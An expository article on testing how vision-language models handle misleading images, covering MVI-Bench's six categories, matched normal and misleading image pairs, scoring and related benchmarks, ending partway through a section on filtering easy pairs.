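# Testing how robust vision-language models are to misleading images

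## What counts as a misleading image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about what a camera recorded. A robust model keeps answering correctly when the input gets harder. Researchers have tested robustness by putting false statements into the question, altering pixels to cause errors, and moving objects to odd places in the frame. Newer research uses unaltered pictures that are still easy to misread. For example, the stools in a photograph look like mushrooms, or what looks like a van on the road ahead is actually a picture of a van.

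*MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,248 questions about misleading images and their harmless counterparts. It covers six kinds of misleading image, grouped by whether they mislead about what a thing is, what properties it has or how things relate to one another. The paper compares it with earlier tests that each covered only one kind, such as optical illusions or partly hidden objects.

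### From picture to answer

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, which work in sequence. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, write the sequence out. The vision encoder E turns the image I into a set of feature vectors v, lists of numbers that each describe roughly one region of the picture. The connector P (Fan and colleagues call it a projector) converts every vector to the length that the language model uses for words, so that picture and question end up in one format. The language model M then takes the converted features h together with the question Q and writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In symbols:

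v = E(I), then h = P(v), then R_t = M(h, Q, R_1 … R_(t−1))

where R_t is the token at step t. Each new token depends on the picture, the question and whatever part of the answer already exists.

The language model receives the encoder's features, not the picture itself. If the encoder produces nearly the same features for a stool and for a mushroom, no later stage can restore the difference, which is why Fan and colleagues treat the encoder as the limit on the whole system's performance. Training also gives the language model prior knowledge, in the form of expectations about how things usually are and what people usually say about them. It can therefore answer most questions about a picture fluently without receiving any information from the picture.

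In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. Chen and colleagues give each question four options. Only one is correct, and at least one of the wrong options (the distractors) fits the misleading cue. The options for the stool photograph, for example, probably include one that mentions mushrooms.

A four-option question is easy to score, but it measures only which of the given answers the model picks. Random guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores well below that on some group of images is probably choosing the distractor because of something in the images. The options also suggest the mistaken reading to a model that might never have mentioned mushrooms unprompted. They suggest the correct reading too, so the score can overestimate or underestimate how well the model would do in open conversation. Language models also tend to pick certain option letters regardless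 of the image, so Chen and colleagues shuffle the options at every query.

### The definition and two examples

A misleading image is an unperturbed image whose visible content makes a particular wrong answer plausible. Its counterpart, a normal image, has similar content without the misleading cue.

An image is "unperturbed" if nobody has computed changes to its pixels to make a model fail. The image need not be a photograph. Nearly a fifth of the misleading images in MVI-Bench come from an image generator, and they count because they still mislead through the scene that anyone can see in them.

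A misleading image favours a particular mistake, which a tester can write down in advance and build a distractor around. Heavy blur, by contrast, makes every question harder without favouring any specific mistake. It also follows that an image misleads only relative to a question. The stool photograph is harmless if the question is whether the scene is indoors.

Finally, the image must contain enough information for viewers to work out the correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe people who first mistake the stools for mushrooms, then correct themselves using context and general knowledge. If careful viewers could not agree on the answer, the image would be ambiguous, and we could learn little about a model from its error.

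The second example is a roadside billboard with a picture of a truck. According to Wu (2024), in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says*, the carmaker Li Auto acknowledged that the driving system of one of its L9 Pro cars had mistaken the picture for a real truck parked ahead. The car braked abruptly on a highway in Hubei province, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Chinese media reported the accident in May 2024. A year earlier, another Li Auto model had made an emergency stop for a picture of a runner. The truck mistake matches one of the six kinds that Chen and colleagues test, in which a model fails to tell an actual object from a photograph or painting of it.

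Reports differ on the equipment. Carscoops, a car-news site, lists lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) among the car's sensors. The Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024) reported Li Auto's customer service as saying that the L9 Pro detects obstacles ahead with cameras and millimetre-wave radar. It also quoted an engineer who said that such false detections are fairly common and that a system can rule some of them out when the apparent object meets the ground too high up in the scene. The information needed to correct the error was therefore plausibly in view, as it is with the stools. None of these reports describes the driving system as a VLM, and the accident is no evidence about how often VLMs make this mistake, but it does show that the mistake occurs outside laboratories and can cause accidents.

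### Other ways to make a model err

The simplest alternative is to leave the image unchanged and mislead through the text. *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM. The model correctly answered that there was no cat in an image, but described a cat when asked what colour the cat was. The paper's test, MAD-Bench, contains 1,000 pairs of an image and a misleading question, 778 of them about objects that are not in the image. OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o resisted about 82% of the false premises, and Qwen-VL-Chat resisted 74%. The other sixteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, resisted between 4% and 50%.

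Qian and colleagues then added a paragraph to the prompt that told the model to check the question against the picture. The score of one small model, MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5, rose from 19% to 82%. The pictures had not changed, which suggests that much of the necessary information was already reaching the language model. However, every prompt in the set contains a false premise, so a model that had only become more likely to object would also score well.

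Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, avoid part of this difficulty by asking each question twice. They first record the model's answer to the plain question. They then repeat it with a hint that points to a wrong answer, either openly ("The true answer is No") or indirectly, as when a note that blue buses are rare in cities accompanies a picture of a blue bus. Their measure is the misleading rate:

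misleading rate = answers right before the hint and wrong after it / answers right before the hint

After a single deceptive cue, twelve open models changed a previously correct answer in 65% of cases. This rate counts only questions that the model had answered correctly from the same picture, so poor vision cannot explain most of the changes, except where the first answer was a lucky guess. Dang and colleagues also report average rates of 67% for explicit hints and 81% for indirect ones on their own benchmark, but they built it from items that had already misled at least six of the twelve models, so those rates apply to questions selected for difficulty. Further training on 2,000 examples with misleading hints lowered the rates to 7% and 33%. Training therefore seems able to greatly reduce how often explicit hints mislead the models.

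Chen and colleagues argue that real users rarely attempt this kind of deliberate deception, whereas misleading images occur naturally. This is convincing for a sentence like "The true answer is No", but less so for the question about the cat, which someone who misremembers a photograph could ask in good faith. A stronger reason to separate misleading text from misleading images is that a model can check the text against the image, but can check a misleading image only by examining it more closely or using its general knowledge.

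A hallucination is an output that does not match what the image contains, whatever the reason. If a model described an ordinary kitchen and mentioned a dog that wasn't there, it would be hallucinating without any misleading cue. A misleading image can also prompt a hallucination, as when a model reports mushrooms where there are stools. A benchmark that measures only hallucinations would count this error without recording that a misleading image prompted it.

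An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes and adds to an input to make a model fail. The change may be too small for a person to notice and need not resemble anything. The wrong answer comes from a weakness in how the model processes numbers, so a person looking at the same image has no reason to make the same mistake.

The last neighbouring category is ordinary variation. In V2R-Bench, Fan and colleagues vary the position, size, orientation and background of objects and check whether models' answers stay correct and stable. GPT-4o was the best of 21 models at recognising objects in different positions, but it named only 31.5% of them correctly in a task with 90 possible classes. Stability alone is a poor guide. A version of LLaVA-1.6 named 1.7% of the objects correctly in that task but scored 96.8 out of 100 for robustness, because it was wrong in much the same way wherever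 the object was.

Most of V2R-Bench falls outside the definition of a misleading image, but its background changes can fit it. Moving an arrow to the edge of the frame, for example, does not suggest any particular wrong direction. In one item with a changed background, the image shows a fish against a blue sky, and the model's answer mentions a flying bird. The visible content favours that specific mistake, so the item would fit into a test of misleading images.

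### When the picture is beside the point

Han, Lian and colleagues (2024) describe a harder case for the definition in *The Instinctive Bias*, an early study of pictures that fit the topic of a question but not its answer. They asked LLaVA a question whose correct answer was Cairns, the Australian city. The model answered correctly from the text alone, but when they added a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, it gave an answer based on the tower.

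Han and colleagues scaled this up to 7,308 text-image pairs. GPT-4 wrote general-knowledge questions, each with one correct and five wrong answers, and an image generator produced a picture for every answer. Han and colleagues call a picture of the correct answer factual and a picture of a wrong one spurious. Across nine models, accuracy was on average 19 percentage points lower with spurious pictures than with factual ones. In the four models they examined more closely, accuracy with factual pictures was about the same as with no picture, so the drop comes from the spurious pictures and not from factual ones giving the answer away.

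The Eiffel Tower image might count as misleading under a literal reading of the definition, because nobody has perturbed it and it makes a particular wrong answer plausible. Yet nothing in the picture looks like something else, and a model could identify the tower perfectly and still fail by assuming that the picture shows the answer.

The two kinds of test reward opposite behaviour. If a model ignored every image, its score would not drop on Han and colleagues' questions. The two LLaVA-1.5 models came close to this, with drops of 0.02 and 0.05, which Han and colleagues attribute to training data that taught them to rely less on inessential images. But ignoring the image would leave a model guessing on a question about stools and mushrooms. It is better to reserve the term "misleading image" for questions about what the image itself shows, and to treat the Eiffel Tower example as a test of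 whether a model can tell that a picture is irrelevant.

### Two routes to the same wrong answer

Even within this narrower definition, a model can arrive at the distractor in two ways. The encoder and connector may produce features that resemble those of a mushroom, which leads the language model to answer "mushroom". Or the features may be good enough, but the model answers from prior knowledge instead. Qian and colleagues similarly attribute hallucination, apart from problems with training data, to a limited understanding of the image and to the language model's bias.

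When a model mistakes a fish in the sky for a bird, Fan and colleagues attribute the error to inference from context, since things in the sky are usually birds. But the error could also be perceptual, because a fish has a tapered body and fins, and a weak encoder might well produce bird-like features from it.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how the two combine, though no VLM need compute anything of the kind:

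odds of bird over fish = odds from the visual features × odds from expectation

If the visual features favour fish by 5 to 1, but expectation favours bird by 100 to 1 for anything in the sky, the combined odds are 20 to 1 for bird. The model is then wrong even though its visual evidence pointed to the right answer. If expectation is neutral and the features themselves favour bird by 5 to 1, the model also answers bird. The two cases can't be distinguished from the chosen option alone. Mixtures of the two are also possible, since expectation counts for more when the visual evidence is faint.

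The difference matters for repairing the model. A better vision encoder should help when stools and mushrooms yield similar features, but it will do little for a model that had adequate features and overrode them. Comparing accuracy on a misleading image and a normal one is not enough to identify the cause, because the normal image often shows the more usual situation, and either cause would then lower accuracy on the misleading one.

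Correct answers raise the same problem. If the right option is also the most common one in real life, a model can choose it without using the image, and the test will wrongly count this as resistance to the misleading cue.

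## Choosing the kinds of misleading image to test

No test can include every kind of misleading image, and the selection limits what we can conclude from the result. A model that never mistakes a billboard for a truck may still miscount the people in a room with a mirror, and a test without mirrors would miss that error.

Chen and colleagues sort the six categories of MVI-Bench into three levels: concepts, attributes and relationships. Each category has roughly 100 matched pairs. A pair consists of a normal image and a misleading one, both with the same question and answer options.

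### Three levels and six categories

Concept-level images mislead about what a thing is. In one category, visual resemblance, an object looks like another kind of object, as the stools look like mushrooms. The tester could ask, "What is standing on the floor?" The other category, representation confusion, includes the billboard with the truck. For that image, the tester could ask whether there is a truck on the road ahead.

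The attribute level has one category, material confusion, for errors about texture, material or other physical properties. An example would be an image of a plastic table top with a wood-grain print and a peeling corner that reveals the plastic. The question is what the table top is made of, and "wood" is the distractor.

At the relationship level, a model misreads how things are arranged, which parts belong together or how an object relates to its surroundings. The mirror reflection category covers virtual images that a model mistakes for real objects. If three people sit beside a mirrored wall in a café and the model is asked how many people are there, "six" is the obvious distractor. In occlusion confusion, one thing hides part of another. MVI-Bench includes a photograph of two overlapping books with a question about how many there are, which would fit this category.

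The last category, visual illusion, includes complex spatial arrangements, lighting and deceptive perspective. In a familiar example, a tourist seems to prop up the Leaning Tower of Pisa. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether the person in such a photograph is touching the tower. Their test, VIA-Bench, covers illusions and anomalies.

### Where the levels come from

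The three levels come from research on text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how language models trained only on text acquire knowledge that later helps them with images. They used a language model to label passages from a pool of about 300 billion tokens. A passage counted as "visual concept" if it named things such as objects, people or scenes, as "visual attribute" if it described properties such as colour, size, shape or texture, and as "visual relationship" if it described spatial arrangements or parts and wholes. They then trained language models on different proportions of each kind of text, connected them to a vision encoder and compared their answers to visual questions. A small amount of text about the visual world improved the answers a lot, but adding more soon brought little further benefit.

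Chen and colleagues call these three labels visual primitives and treat them as the core of visual cognition. The labels cover much of what people ask about a picture: what is there, what it is like and how it is arranged. But Han, Tong and colleagues used them to sort text, and their training experiments don't show that mistakes about images fall into the same three groups.

The labels also overlap heavily. In literary text, 33.4% of passages received the concept label and 27.9% the relationship label, but only 33.5% fell into the pooled category that combines all three labels. Nearly every passage about how things are arranged also names the things. The same is probably true of images, since a model that misjudges where a mirror image belongs will almost always misjudge what it is too.

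Chen and colleagues leave out that pooled category, called "visual combination", to isolate the effect of each level. The overall score on MVI-Bench already combines the three levels, but the omission excludes images that mislead in several ways at once, such as a room with both a mirror and a life-size poster of a person. A good reason to avoid such images is that if a model miscounts the people in that room, the tester cannot tell whether the mirror or the poster was responsible. However, real rooms can contain both, and together they might cause more errors than their separate effects suggest.

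A tester could check this with four versions of the room: one with neither cue, one with only the mirror, one with only the poster and one with both. Suppose accuracy is 90% with neither cue and 70% with either one alone. Each cue then preserves 70/90 of the correct answers. If the cues act independently, accuracy with both should be about

90% × (70/90)² = 54%

A result well below 54% would suggest that the cues reinforce each other. However, each question now needs four images instead of two.

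### Four ways to sort the same images

Hou and colleagues divide misleading images differently, with separate classes for illusions of colour, of motion, and of geometry and space. Another class is for gestalt illusions, in which an overall pattern obscures a detail, such as the odd one out among repeated shapes. A "general" class covers the other illusions, including leaves that resemble birds, deceptive paintings and mirrors. The final class, anomalies, consists mainly of images of hands and feet with extra or missing fingers or toes.

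The IllusionReasoning test in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 650 real-world photographs, sorted by what causes the mistake. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) uses new drawings of 25 illusions from perception science, of which eleven are geometric and only one concerns depth.

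The table compares the four schemes. Its last two columns show where each scheme would put two example images. The first shows a person doubled by a mirror. The second is the checker-shadow illusion, in which two squares of a chequered board are the same grey but the one in shadow looks lighter.

| Scheme | Classes | Sorts mainly by | Person doubled by a mirror | Checker shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
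| MVI-Bench (Chen and colleagues) | Visual resemblance, representation confusion, material confusion, mirror reflection, occlusion confusion, visual illusion | What the model misjudges, though the relationship categories follow causes | Mirror reflection | Visual illusion |
| VIA-Bench (Hou and colleagues) | Colour, motion, gestalt, geometric and spatial, general illusions, anomalies | What the viewer misjudges, plus a class for leftovers and one for violated expectations | General illusions | Colour |
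| IllusionReasoning (Zhao and colleagues) | Morphology, colour and background, space, light and shadow, association | What causes the misjudgment | Light and shadow | Light and shadow |
| Watanabe | Geometric, lightness, colour, illusory contours, motion, depth | Which visual process the illusion involves | No class | Lightness |

If images are sorted by what the model misjudges, a low score shows users which questions to distrust, such as questions about material. If they are sorted by cause, it shows which scenes to distrust. This is often more useful in practice, because someone who installs a camera can see beforehand whether the room has mirrors. Watanabe's classes are the natural choice for comparing models with human vision. But a VLM may not share the human visual processes behind those classes, so failing on "motion" illusions would not show that the model has anything like a human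 motion system.

Sorting images by cause also has difficulties. Zhao and colleagues list occlusion under morphology when it misleads about the shape of a single object, and under space when it misleads about how several objects relate. Three annotators independently chose a cause for each image and settled disagreements by majority vote. But one of the tasks requires models to pick two of the five causes for each image, so the designers seem to accept that one cause may not be enough.

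The choice of categories also affects how broad a test appears. Chen and colleagues count IllusionVQA, an earlier test, as covering only one of their six categories, visual illusion. Zhao and colleagues describe the same test as having twelve categories. Both can be right, because MVI-Bench puts into one category much of what other schemes split into several. According to Chen and colleagues' comparison, MVI-Bench does include mirrors, materials and pictures of things, which IllusionVQA lacks. But its roughly 100 pairs of visual illusions have to cover lighting, perspective and spatial arrangement.

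### Problems with the six categories

The biggest problem with Chen and colleagues' taxonomy is that it uses two different criteria. Categories at the concept and attribute levels depend on what the model gets wrong, while those at the relationship level depend on what causes the error. Occlusion, for instance, is at the relationship level, but it often leads a model to misidentify an object, which is an error about a concept. Lighting effects are also at the relationship level, but one of them, the checker shadow, leads to an error about brightness, which is an attribute.

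Mirrors and posters can both make a model count a person who isn't there, yet posters belong to the concept level and mirrors to the relationship level. The separation is defensible, because a reflection corresponds to something real in front of the mirror and the geometry of the room helps to explain it, while a poster can show anything. Even so, a difference between the average scores of two levels would be hard to interpret, so the six categories are more informative than the three levels.

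The attribute level is also narrow. Han, Tong and colleagues mention colour, size, shape, texture and style as attributes, but MVI-Bench tests only material confusion at this level. The visual illusion category can include colours and sizes distorted by lighting or perspective, but those results count towards relationships. Number has no category either, although some questions ask for a count. A low score at the attribute level therefore shows that a model has trouble with materials, but is little evidence of how it handles colours or sizes.

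Some images fit more than one category. Zhao and colleagues use a photograph of a van with a convertible painted on its side, which is both a case of representation confusion and an illusion that depends on perspective. Chen and colleagues had reviewers check, among other things, whether each pair fitted its intended category. On a sample of 200 questions, agreement between annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). But approving a proposed category is easier than choosing one of six without a suggestion. A stricter check would give reviewers the unlabelled images and let them name a second category where one fits. The tester could then compute scores with and without the images that fit two categories.

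Several kinds of misleading image have no clear place in MVI-Bench. One is an anomaly such as a hand with six fingers, where "five" is a plausible wrong answer because people nearly always have five. Such anomalies test whether a model relies on prior knowledge instead of the image, but of the four schemes only VIA-Bench has a class for them, and it consists mainly of fingers and toes. MVI-Bench also lacks camouflage, meaning an object that blends into its background without anything covering it. Zhao and colleagues include camouflage under colour and background.

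None of the four schemes has a class for misleading charts. Suppose a bar chart shows the values 96 and 98 on an axis that starts at 95. The second bar is three times as tall as the first, although its value is only about 2% larger. A model that reads the heights and ignores the axis would report a huge difference. The schemes also have no class for misleading written text. For example, a label that reads "lemon" on an apple suggests a specific wrong answer to the question of which fruit it is. The image fits the definition of a misleading image because the label is visible content.

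Researchers may also have good reasons to exclude a class. Watanabe leaves out impossible objects, along with ambiguous figures and faces, because they have no single correct answer. Hou and colleagues include impossible objects such as the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three bars that could not meet as shown. They ask whether the figure could exist in three dimensions, which has a definite answer. Whether a class is testable can therefore depend on the question asked.

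### Choosing categories for a particular use

A developer with a specific use in mind does not need a complete taxonomy. It is more important to find the misleading scenes that the system will meet and that could lead to costly mistakes. One way to do this is as follows:

1. List the questions that the system has to answer from images, with the wrong answers that would do harm.
2. For each of those wrong answers, look for ordinary scenes that could suggest it. Zhao and colleagues' five causes are a good checklist, to which one can add written text, charts and anomalies.
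3. Drop scenes that don't occur in the intended setting, and scenes where careful viewers cannot work out the answer from the image.
4. Group the remaining scenes by their main cause, and merge groups that are too small to give a reliable score.
5. Decide how much each group should count before looking at any results.

The fourth step depends on how much precision the developer needs. If a model answers a share p of n independent images correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

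1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 600 misleading images, six categories of 100 will usually be more useful than twenty of 30, because the accuracy estimate for each category is more precise. At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 percentage points either way for 100 images and 18 points for 30.

The fifth step matters because Chen and colleagues use roughly equal numbers of images in each category, but the categories are not equally common in real life. If a model gets 80% right in one category and 50% in another, the plain average is 65%. If the first category accounts for nine in ten of the misleading scenes in the intended setting, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. The weights can also reflect how serious a mistake would be, since even a rare one can be very serious. It is best to keep enough images in each category for a reliable score and apply the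 weights afterwards.

The kinds of misleading image worth testing depend on how the model will be used. A household robot will encounter mirrors and glass doors every day, and it needs to tell materials apart to grip a glass differently from a plastic cup, but charts hardly matter for it. For photo search, resemblance and written text are important, but representation confusion may not be a mistake, because someone who searches for "horse" may be happy to find a painting of one. The developer has to decide what users want before writing the correct answers for the test.

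Driving is a good example because the consequences of a mistake are clear. The Li Auto accident shows that a picture of a vehicle can lead to needless braking, but the opposite mistake, dismissing a real truck as a picture, could be worse. The table applies the first three steps to a system that answers questions about images from a car's front camera. The scenes are examples, and a developer would replace them with cases from driving records.

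| Question | Misleading scene | Category | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a vehicle in the lane ahead? | A billboard shows a truck | Representation confusion | Include |
| Is anyone about to cross? | A parked car hides most of a child | Occlusion confusion | Include |
| Is a car coming from the left? | A glass shopfront reflects a car from the right | Mirror reflection | Include |
| Is the lane blocked? | A white trailer stands against a bright sky | Camouflage (not in MVI-Bench) | Add |
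| What is the speed limit? | A lorry carries a sticker with its own speed limit | Written text (not in MVI-Bench) | Add |
| Is there a hole in the road? | A dark shadow looks like a hole | Visual illusion | Include, lighting only |
| Is there a rock on the road? | A crumpled paper bag looks like a rock | Visual resemblance | Include |
| Is the road icy? | Clear ice looks like wet asphalt | Material confusion | Leave out unless viewers can tell |

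This leaves seven categories. Four are little changed from MVI-Bench, and camouflage and written text are new. Visual illusion now covers only lighting effects, since drivers don't need to compare the lengths of lines. With 100 misleading images in each category, the test needs 700 matched pairs. If that is too many, the developer could first merge the shadow and the paper bag into one category of false obstacles, because both mistakes would make the car brake or swerve for no reason.

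Ice, the hardest case, may well be the most dangerous item in the table. But if careful viewers can't tell it from water in the camera image, the developer should test the car's other sensors for ice instead of adding an unanswerable question.

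## Building matched pairs of images and questions

A test like the one for driving needs a normal image for each of its 700 misleading ones, which roughly doubles the work. The extra images are worth making because accuracy on misleading images alone doesn't show whether the misleading cue caused the errors. Suppose a model correctly counts the people in 60 of 100 rooms with mirrors. If it gets 95 right once the mirrors are gone, the mirrors probably caused most of its mistakes. If it gets only 62 right, it is bad at counting people with or without mirrors.

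Chen and colleagues built 624 pairs for this kind of comparison. The most interesting pairs are those where a model is right only on the normal image, but guessing produces some of these too. A model that picks at random among four options will be right on the normal image and wrong on the misleading one in 0.25 × 0.75 = 19% of pairs, and the reverse will happen just as often. A single pair therefore proves little. What counts is how much more often the cue seems to hurt than to help:

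Acc_n − Acc_m = share of pairs right only on the normal image − share right only on the misleading image

Normal images can also reveal when a model reached a correct answer by mistake. For example, the misleading photograph of the two overlapping books also shows a receipt. The model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that there were two books, but it gave the same answer for the normal image, which contains only one. It had probably counted the receipt as a book and the two overlapping books as one, so its errors cancelled out. Chen and colleagues found that in about 4% of cases, models answered correctly for the misleading image but incorrectly for the normal one.

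### Tests without pairs

*IllusionVQA* (Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024) contains 374 pictures of optical illusions, selected from more than 3,500 collected from websites. It has 439 questions with three to six options each, of which 435 were used for testing. The best model, GPT-4V, answered 63% correctly, while the majority vote of three people was right on 91%. The dataset has no normal images for comparison, so we can't tell how many of GPT-4V's errors came from the illusions and how many from questions that would have been hard anyway.

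In a second task, Shahgir and colleagues asked models which of two drawings showed a geometrically impossible object. GPT-4V got at most 49.7% right, where guessing would give 25%. To test whether the format caused the errors, they showed models pairs of sports cars and asked which car was of a given brand. GPT-4V and Gemini Pro made no mistakes, so they could evidently handle the format. But photographs of cars differ from drawings of impossible objects in many ways, so a closer control would be the same drawing with the impossible joint corrected.

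O-Bench, a test of how models handle partly hidden objects, came very close to having matched pairs. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with photographs in which an object was fully visible. GPT-4o suggested something that could plausibly appear in the scene, an image generator produced it, and software pasted it into the photograph. After two rounds of manual screening, 1,365 of 40,000 composites remained, and the team attached 4,588 questions to them.

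Pasting an object onto a photograph makes the correct answers unusually reliable, because the original photograph shows what is behind the object. For example, one question is how many tyres a partly hidden truck has (twelve). The originals would also have made excellent normal images, since they differ from the composites only by the pasted object, but all the questions are about the composites. If a model answers "ten", we don't know whether it would have miscounted the tyres with the whole truck in view. In some composites the pasted object doesn't cover the target, so we can compare results between different scenes, but not for the same object with and without something in front of it.

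Unpaired tests are still useful because they take less work to build and can include illusions for which nobody can make a convincing normal version. Researchers can also use them to rank models, though the lowest-ranked model is not necessarily the one that the illusions mislead most.

### Finding images and removing the cue

For MVI-Bench, three trained people collected image pairs by hand. They took natural images from several international social media platforms and used the image generator Seedream for kinds of misleading images that were rare or of poor quality on those platforms. Most of the normal images are edited versions of other images, typically with the misleading cue removed.

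How hard it is to build a matched pair depends on the misleading cue. An editor can replace a mirror with a plain wall without changing the people in front of it. But when the cue is the shape of an object, as with stools that look like mushrooms, the editor has to replace the stools with ordinary ones. The new stools may also be larger or easier to see, so the images would differ in more than the cue. It is best to decide before editing which features affect the difficulty of the question, such as the object's size and how much of it is visible, and to keep those constant.

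Chen and colleagues checked the similarity of paired images with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Chen and colleagues report high similarity within pairs in all six categories, so it is unlikely that many pairs show entirely different scenes. But high similarity doesn't establish that the cue is the only difference. CLIP's features summarise the whole image, and changing a small object that determines the answer may hardly affect them. Unrelated photographs also tend to score well above zero, so the similarity within pairs is more informative when compared with that of randomly chosen images from the same category.

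Liu and colleagues pasted the new object in as a separate layer, which left everything outside it unaltered. A tester who edits this way can check the pair more strictly, by subtracting one image from the other and confirming that they differ only where the object was added. This check doesn't work if an image generator redraws the whole picture, because the generator may change small details everywhere.

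### Writing one question for both images

The question must make sense for both images, so it can't mention the cue. "How many people are there, not counting reflections?" would be odd for an image of a room without a mirror, and it would give the model a hint about the mirror in the other image. The options must include the correct answer for each image and a distractor that fits the cue.

Where possible, Shahgir and colleagues included the most likely misreading of the illusion among the wrong answer options. For a grid of white cells, some of which look pale yellow, one option lists those cells. They also collected incorrect descriptions from VLMs, some of which were given only the question. They then edited all the wrong options by hand.

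The answers that models give without the image are also useful for building matched pairs. For the question "What is standing on the floor?", a tester could offer "stools", "mushrooms", "chairs" and "vases". "Mushrooms" fits the cue, while a model that ignores the image might guess "chairs". A model that often picks "chairs" has a different problem from one that often picks "mushrooms". If a single option fits both the cue and the model's likely guess without the image, the tester can't tell these problems apart.

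Chen and colleagues had people write all the questions. In *MVP-Bench*, Li, Xie and Kan (2024) instead used ChatGPT to generate questions about pairs of natural and manipulated photographs of people. Two of the three researchers then checked all 3,205 questions and kept the 1,872 that both accepted. Automation saves writing time, but at this rate a tester has to review about 1.7 questions for each one kept.

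In MVI-Bench, additional reviewers independently checked each pair's answers and its "normal" and "misleading" labels, and they discarded controversial cases. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.93 on 200 questions comes from this review. Kappa corrects the observed agreement P_o for the agreement P_e that would occur by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A kappa of 0.93 means that reviewers agreed in 96.5% of cases if they would agree by chance half the time, or in 99.3% if they approve nearly everything and would agree by chance 90% of the time. Either way, the agreement is very high. As with the categories, though, it would be stricter to have reviewers answer the question themselves before they see the key.

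### Whether the correct answer should change

A tester can often choose whether the two images in a pair have the same correct answer. The table shows both options for four misleading images, with the correct answer for each misleading image in brackets.

| Misleading image and question | Normal image with the same answer | Normal image with a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three people sit beside a mirror. How many people are there? (three) | Three people sit beside a plain wall | Six people sit in a room without a mirror |
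| A billboard shows a truck. Is there a truck on the road ahead? (no) | The billboard shows no truck | A real truck is on the road |
| A plastic table top has a wood-grain print. What is it made of? (plastic) | The plastic is plain white | The table top is solid wood |
| Two books overlap. How many are there? (two) | The two books lie apart | There is only one book |

If both images in a pair have the same correct answer, ideally only the misleading cue differs between them, so it is fair to attribute a drop in accuracy to the cue. But a model can look robust without using the images, for example by always answering that there is no truck on the road.

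If the correct answer differs between the two images in a pair, a model that always gives the same answer can't be right about both. Li and colleagues therefore ask the same yes/no question about both images, with "yes" correct for one and "no" for the other. One of their scores gives credit only if the model answers every question about the pair correctly. For a pair with one such question, a model that always says "yes" gets half of the individual answers right but no complete pairs. A model that guesses at random for each image gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

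If the two images in a pair have different correct answers, one answer may be easier or more popular than the other. A model that tends to say "one" when unsure how many books there are will do better on normal images with one book than on misleading images with two overlapping books, even if the overlap doesn't confuse it. A tester can reduce this problem by varying which answer belongs to the normal image. In some pairs, for example, the normal image could show two books and the misleading image could show a single book whose cover makes it look like two.

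The normal images in the last column of the table also test something different. Replacing the billboard with a real truck tests whether a model can tell trucks from pictures of trucks. Using a billboard without a truck tests whether the picture makes the model perform worse, and a driving system needs to do well on both tests.

Chen and colleagues give a book example in which the two images have different answers, but they don't report how many of the 624 pairs are like this. One of their captions describes pairs as having the same question "and corresponding ground-truth answer", which could mean one shared answer or one for each image. A public copy of their dataset lists an answer for every image but no pair numbers, so users can count the two kinds of pair themselves but would first have to match the images by question and category. The count is worth doing because the same drop in accuracy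 means different things for the two kinds.

For a new test, I would keep the answer the same for both images in most pairs and give some of those pairs a third image with a different answer. Comparing the first two images shows how much harm the cue does, and the third helps catch models that answer without using the image.

### Edited images on only one side

In MVI-Bench, where an image came from depends heavily on whether it is normal or misleading:

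| Source | Normal images | Misleading images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 23.56% | 81.09% |
| Generated | none | 18.91% |
| Edited | 76.44% | none |

A difference in accuracy could therefore come partly from the editing. Visible traces of editing might make normal images harder, in which case the test would underestimate the harm done by misleading cues. But removing a mirror also removes clutter, which might make the question easier for reasons unrelated to reflections. The test would then overestimate the harm.

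Li and colleagues found that twelve models did worse on MVP-Bench's manipulated images than on its natural ones. If editing alone caused this, MVI-Bench's normal images would be harder than they should be, and the real effect of misleading cues would be larger than the measured one. But the manipulated images in MVP-Bench also have different content. In one, a man who was leaning on a wall is in a skateboard park instead. The result is a good reason to worry about image sources, but it doesn't show how large their effect is in MVI-Bench, or even its direction.

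People often post misleading natural photographs with a caption that explains the trick. Both may be in a model's training data, which would make these images easier for the model. Because of this risk, Shahgir and colleagues removed every illusion that GPT-4V could accurately describe. An edited normal image that nobody has published can't have been in the training data, although its original might have been.

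One way to check MVI-Bench is to look only at pairs in which both images are natural. The percentages correspond to 147 natural normal images and 118 generated misleading ones, so there are between 29 and 147 such pairs. With 147 pairs, the drop in accuracy on them could be roughly compared with the drop on the full set, but 29 pairs would be too few.

Test builders can avoid most of the problem by editing both images in a pair. If they remove a mirror from one, they can remove something irrelevant from the other, such as a cup on a distant table. Both images should have the same resolution and be produced with the same software. Another option is to start with a normal photograph in half of the pairs and add the cue, as Liu and colleagues did with their pasted objects, so that both conditions include edited images.

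### Removing pairs that models find easy

MVI-Bench originally had 1,578 questions. Chen and colleagues tested two small models on them, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They considered the pairs that both models answered correctly for both images too easy to separate strong models from weak ones, so they kept only a random portion of them. This removed 330 questions (165 pairs), about a fifth of the set.

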